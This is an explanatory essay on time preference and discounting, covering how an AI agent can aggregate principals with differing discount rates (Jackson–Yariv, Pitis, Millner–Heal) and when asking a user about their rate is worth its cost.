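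It also matters what the unknown rate represents. Suppose 2% and 20% are possible yearly risks that the whole offer disappears, and the user has no time preference. If the offer is still open after ten years, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the lower risk from 50% to 86%. These updated probabilities are the weights in the formula above, so an agent that updates its beliefs will keep to its plan. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, point out that a decision maker with this kind of uncertainty becomes more patient as time passes. But if the unknown rate is the user's taste for having things soon, the agent learns nothing about it from ten years in which the user makes no relevant choices.

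### Why no single rate can represent a group

Jackson and Yariv proved that a group whose members all discount at different rates can't act like one person with a constant rate unless it follows one member's preferences. They assume that each member discounts exponentially and that the group chooses one stream of consumption for everybody. They also assume that the group ranks streams by a smooth utility function and prefers any stream that every member prefers. Finally, the ranking must be time consistent, which they define as meaning that the order of two streams doesn't change when both are delayed equally and doesn't depend on years in which they are identical.

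The proof starts from a theorem by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that such a ranking must use a single discount factor. Jackson and Yariv then show that a compromise factor leads the group to reject a plan that every member wants. Suppose one member cares only about this year (a factor of 0), another weighs every year equally (a factor of 1), and their agent uses 0.5. A plan would add 1 unit this year, remove 6 next year and add 6 the year after. Each member values the plan at 1 unit, but the agent values it at 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects it. The factor must therefore belong to one of the members, and a similar argument shows that the group must adopt that member's other tastes too.

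The theorem applies only when there are at least three dates. For a single choice between $1,000 now and $1,200 in a year, using an average discount factor respects any unanimous preference. Jackson and Yariv also proved that any weighted sum of valuations with different discount factors is present-biased, even though no member is. In the extreme case where members' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a payoff t periods away is 1/(1 + t), a hyperbolic curve.

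People who choose for a group behave much as this predicts. *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports an experiment in which three-quarters of the subjects who acted as "social planners" showed present bias and fewer than 2% were time consistent. The planners allocated tokens that stood for three dates. For a recipient with an assigned discount factor of 0.9, a token for the first date paid 1 cent, one for the second 0.9 cents and one for the third 0.81 cents. Millner and Heal object that the planners made only one-off choices and never had the chance to abandon a plan, so the experiment is evidence against stationarity but provides little evidence about time consistency.

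Their objection to the theorem is similar. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency implicitly requires the group to rank future plans the same way every year. Without that requirement, a group can respect all its members and still keep to its plans if its weights shift as in the formula.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved a related result for AI agents. The principals could be several people or one person's competing goals. When their discount factors can differ, no method of combining their preferences meets all of the following conditions. The principals and the agent must each rank gambles coherently and keep the same preferences about tomorrow when tomorrow comes. The agent must be indifferent between two prospects whenever every principal is. The method must work for any mix of principals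 and give each some influence. Finally, the agent must judge a situation by what lies ahead and not by how it got there, which computer scientists call the Markov property.

A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the agent's valuation must be a fixed weighted sum of the principals' valuations. Take two plans that start tomorrow and that the first principal values equally but the second does not. When the agent evaluates the plans today, the difference between its valuations is discounted by the second principal's factor, because only that principal values the plans differently. The difference must also be discounted by the agent's own factor, so the two factors are equal. Swapping the principals shows that the agent's factor must also equal the first principal's, which is impossible if the principals' factors differ.

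### Giving the agent a memory

Pitis illustrates the problem using an agent that pursues both work and play. Each step of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per step. Each step of work is worth 0.3, with a factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, and playing forever is worth 1.00. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it makes the same calculation, so it plays forever, which is the worst of the three options.

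The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one step, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Playing again and then working is now worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, and working straight away is worth 2.70, so the agent works. The reward for playing now depends on history, since the same act counts for less at the second step than at the first. The agent doesn't need to store the whole history, only one extra number per objective, which is the product of the objective's discount factors so far relative to the agent's own. If the factors are constant, this number depends only on how long the agent has been acting.

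The agent has to know every principal's discount factor and the date on which the weights were equal. A couple who switched to another provider would need to transfer this information, or the new agent would start again with weights of 50% each. The remedy also doesn't determine the agent's overall discount factor. That factor doesn't affect any choice the agent faces at a given moment, because it scales all the weights alike, but the agent needs it to compare situations it could have reached by different routes. Pitis calls the choice of this factor a normative question and doesn't answer it.

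The most serious problem is that the agent follows the preferences of the first day forever. The impatient principal's weight keeps shrinking, and principals who arrive later or change their minds have no influence. Pitis suggests resetting the weights periodically, or "historical discounting," in which the agent mixes some of the current principals' weights into the old ones at each step.

### Couples, firms and successors

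Millner and Heal defend keeping the first day's weights with the story of twins who inherit a fortune at 60, impatient Ada and patient Bertha. Suppose each gets $50,000, earns no interest after inflation, and spends a share of her remaining money every year equal to her discount rate, which is 20% for Ada and 2% for Bertha. This is the best plan for someone with logarithmic utility and no fixed horizon. After ten years Ada has about $6,800 left and Bertha $40,900. An agent that reset the weights and divided the money equally again would take about $17,100 from Bertha because she had spent less.

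Most people would find this unfair, and the same reasoning applies to a couple's savings. An agent can avoid much of the difficulty by giving each spouse a separate account for personal spending, but how to split the money at the start is still a judgment about fairness. If the agent gave the spouses equal weight at the first moment, without scaling the totals, the patient one would get 91% of the money. The spouses can't divide a new roof or a shared holiday, so the agent needs combined weights for those and should keep a record of them. According to Millner and Heal, a 2014 study by Adams and colleagues found that weights that shift over time explain household spending considerably better than a single shared discount factor.

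A couple's disagreement may be partly about forecasts. Jackson and Yariv cite Canadian estimates that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will. She may want to save more because she will probably need the money for longer. The agent can plan for that without treating her as the more patient spouse.

An agent working for a firm should check that each person whose rate it might average is its principal. Suppose a manager who will soon leave discounts at 20%, the owners discount at 2%, and a project costs $1 million now and returns $1.3 million in five years. The project is worth $1.18 million to the owners. Averaging the two discount factors puts its value at $0.83 million, so the agent would reject it. But the manager also works for the owners, so the agent has no reason to give the manager's impatience any weight. If the owners disagree among themselves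 and can borrow or sell shares freely, the agent can decide by market value, for the reason Fisher gave.

Owners of a family company often can't sell, and letting them vote may not help. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, three people have discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1. They can keep the current plan or adopt one of two changes.

| Option | Change in years 1, 2 and 3 | Value at a factor of 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
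|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| C | +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. An agent that had the owners vote on the options in pairs could get any result it wanted by choosing the order, so the owners should fix the order or the voting rule beforehand.

Successive principals are different because the people change. Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers oil, where each generation's citizens decide how much to extract. They think resetting the weights describes such decisions better, since earlier and later generations have no voice in them, but they don't claim that resetting is right. An agent that manages a housing cooperative's repair fund is in a similar position. If it kept the founding members' weights, people who had moved out long ago would still be setting the budget, but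 if it reset the weights whenever the membership changed, any long-term plan could be overturned.

Historical discounting is a compromise, and Pitis's example suggests that earlier principals can lose little by it. The principals' tastes shift over ten steps, from wanting play now to wanting it once every ten steps. With the first day's weights, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 to the first principal but ignores what later ones want. With no memory, it plays for five steps before switching to the new pattern, and the first principal gets 2.635. If it keeps 90% of the old weights at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays once every ten steps. The first principal gets 3.105, or 97% of the maximum. The cooperative's members would still have to adopt such a rule themselves, because an agent shouldn't decide how much influence former members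 have.

### When to ask

Asking a couple about their rates may only confirm that they disagree. With a single user, asking can settle which rate to use, but it is often unnecessary. If the same action is best at every rate the agent considers plausible, the agent should go ahead. For example, an agent that is confident its user's yearly rate is between 5% and 15% should wait a year for $1,200 instead of taking $1,000 now, because the break-even rate is 20%.

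When the choice is between one earlier sum and one later sum, the agent needs to check only the highest and lowest plausible rates. Checking those two rates may not be enough for a plan with a cost in the middle. Option B in the table, for example, appeals to people with discount factors of 0 and 1 but not to someone with a factor of 0.5.

If the plausible rates disagree, the agent should compare the cost of asking with its value, which is

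(average value of the best action once the rate is known) − (value of the best action without knowing it)

Suppose the user's yearly rate is equally likely to be 5% or 40%. As calculated earlier, waiting is then worth either $1,143 or $857 today. The average is $1,000, the same as the immediate payment, so without more information the agent has no reason to prefer either option. If it asks, a patient user gets $1,143 by waiting and an impatient one takes the $1,000, for an average of $1,071, or $71 more than without asking.

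Asking is worth less if the agent already has a good idea of the answer, or if the answer is unreliable. In the earlier example of learning from choices, the agent started with the same two rates and raised the probability of the 40% rate to 81% after seeing the user take $1,000 once.

| Probability that the rate is 40% | Value of a reliable answer | Value of an answer that is right 80% of the time |
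|---|---|---|
| 50% | $71 | $43 |
| 81% | $27 | $0 |
| 99% | $1 | $0 |

The zeros arise because the answer could not change the decision. At 81%, the agent should still think a user who claims to be patient is slightly more likely to be impatient. A vague question about patience may well be this unreliable. "Would you like $1,000 today or $1,200 next year?" is a much better question, because the user makes the decision by answering it.

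Asking is also worth more when the sums are larger. For a choice between $10 now and $12 in a year, a reliable answer is worth at most 71 cents. A one-minute question costs 50 cents if the person values their time at $30 an hour, and the interruption may cost more. The agent would do better to ask once for a rule that covers a hundred such choices, which would be worth up to $71.

These figures leave out whatever the user gains by deciding personally. That matters little for a $12 refund. For a pension withdrawal, the agent should ask even if it is 99% sure of the answer.
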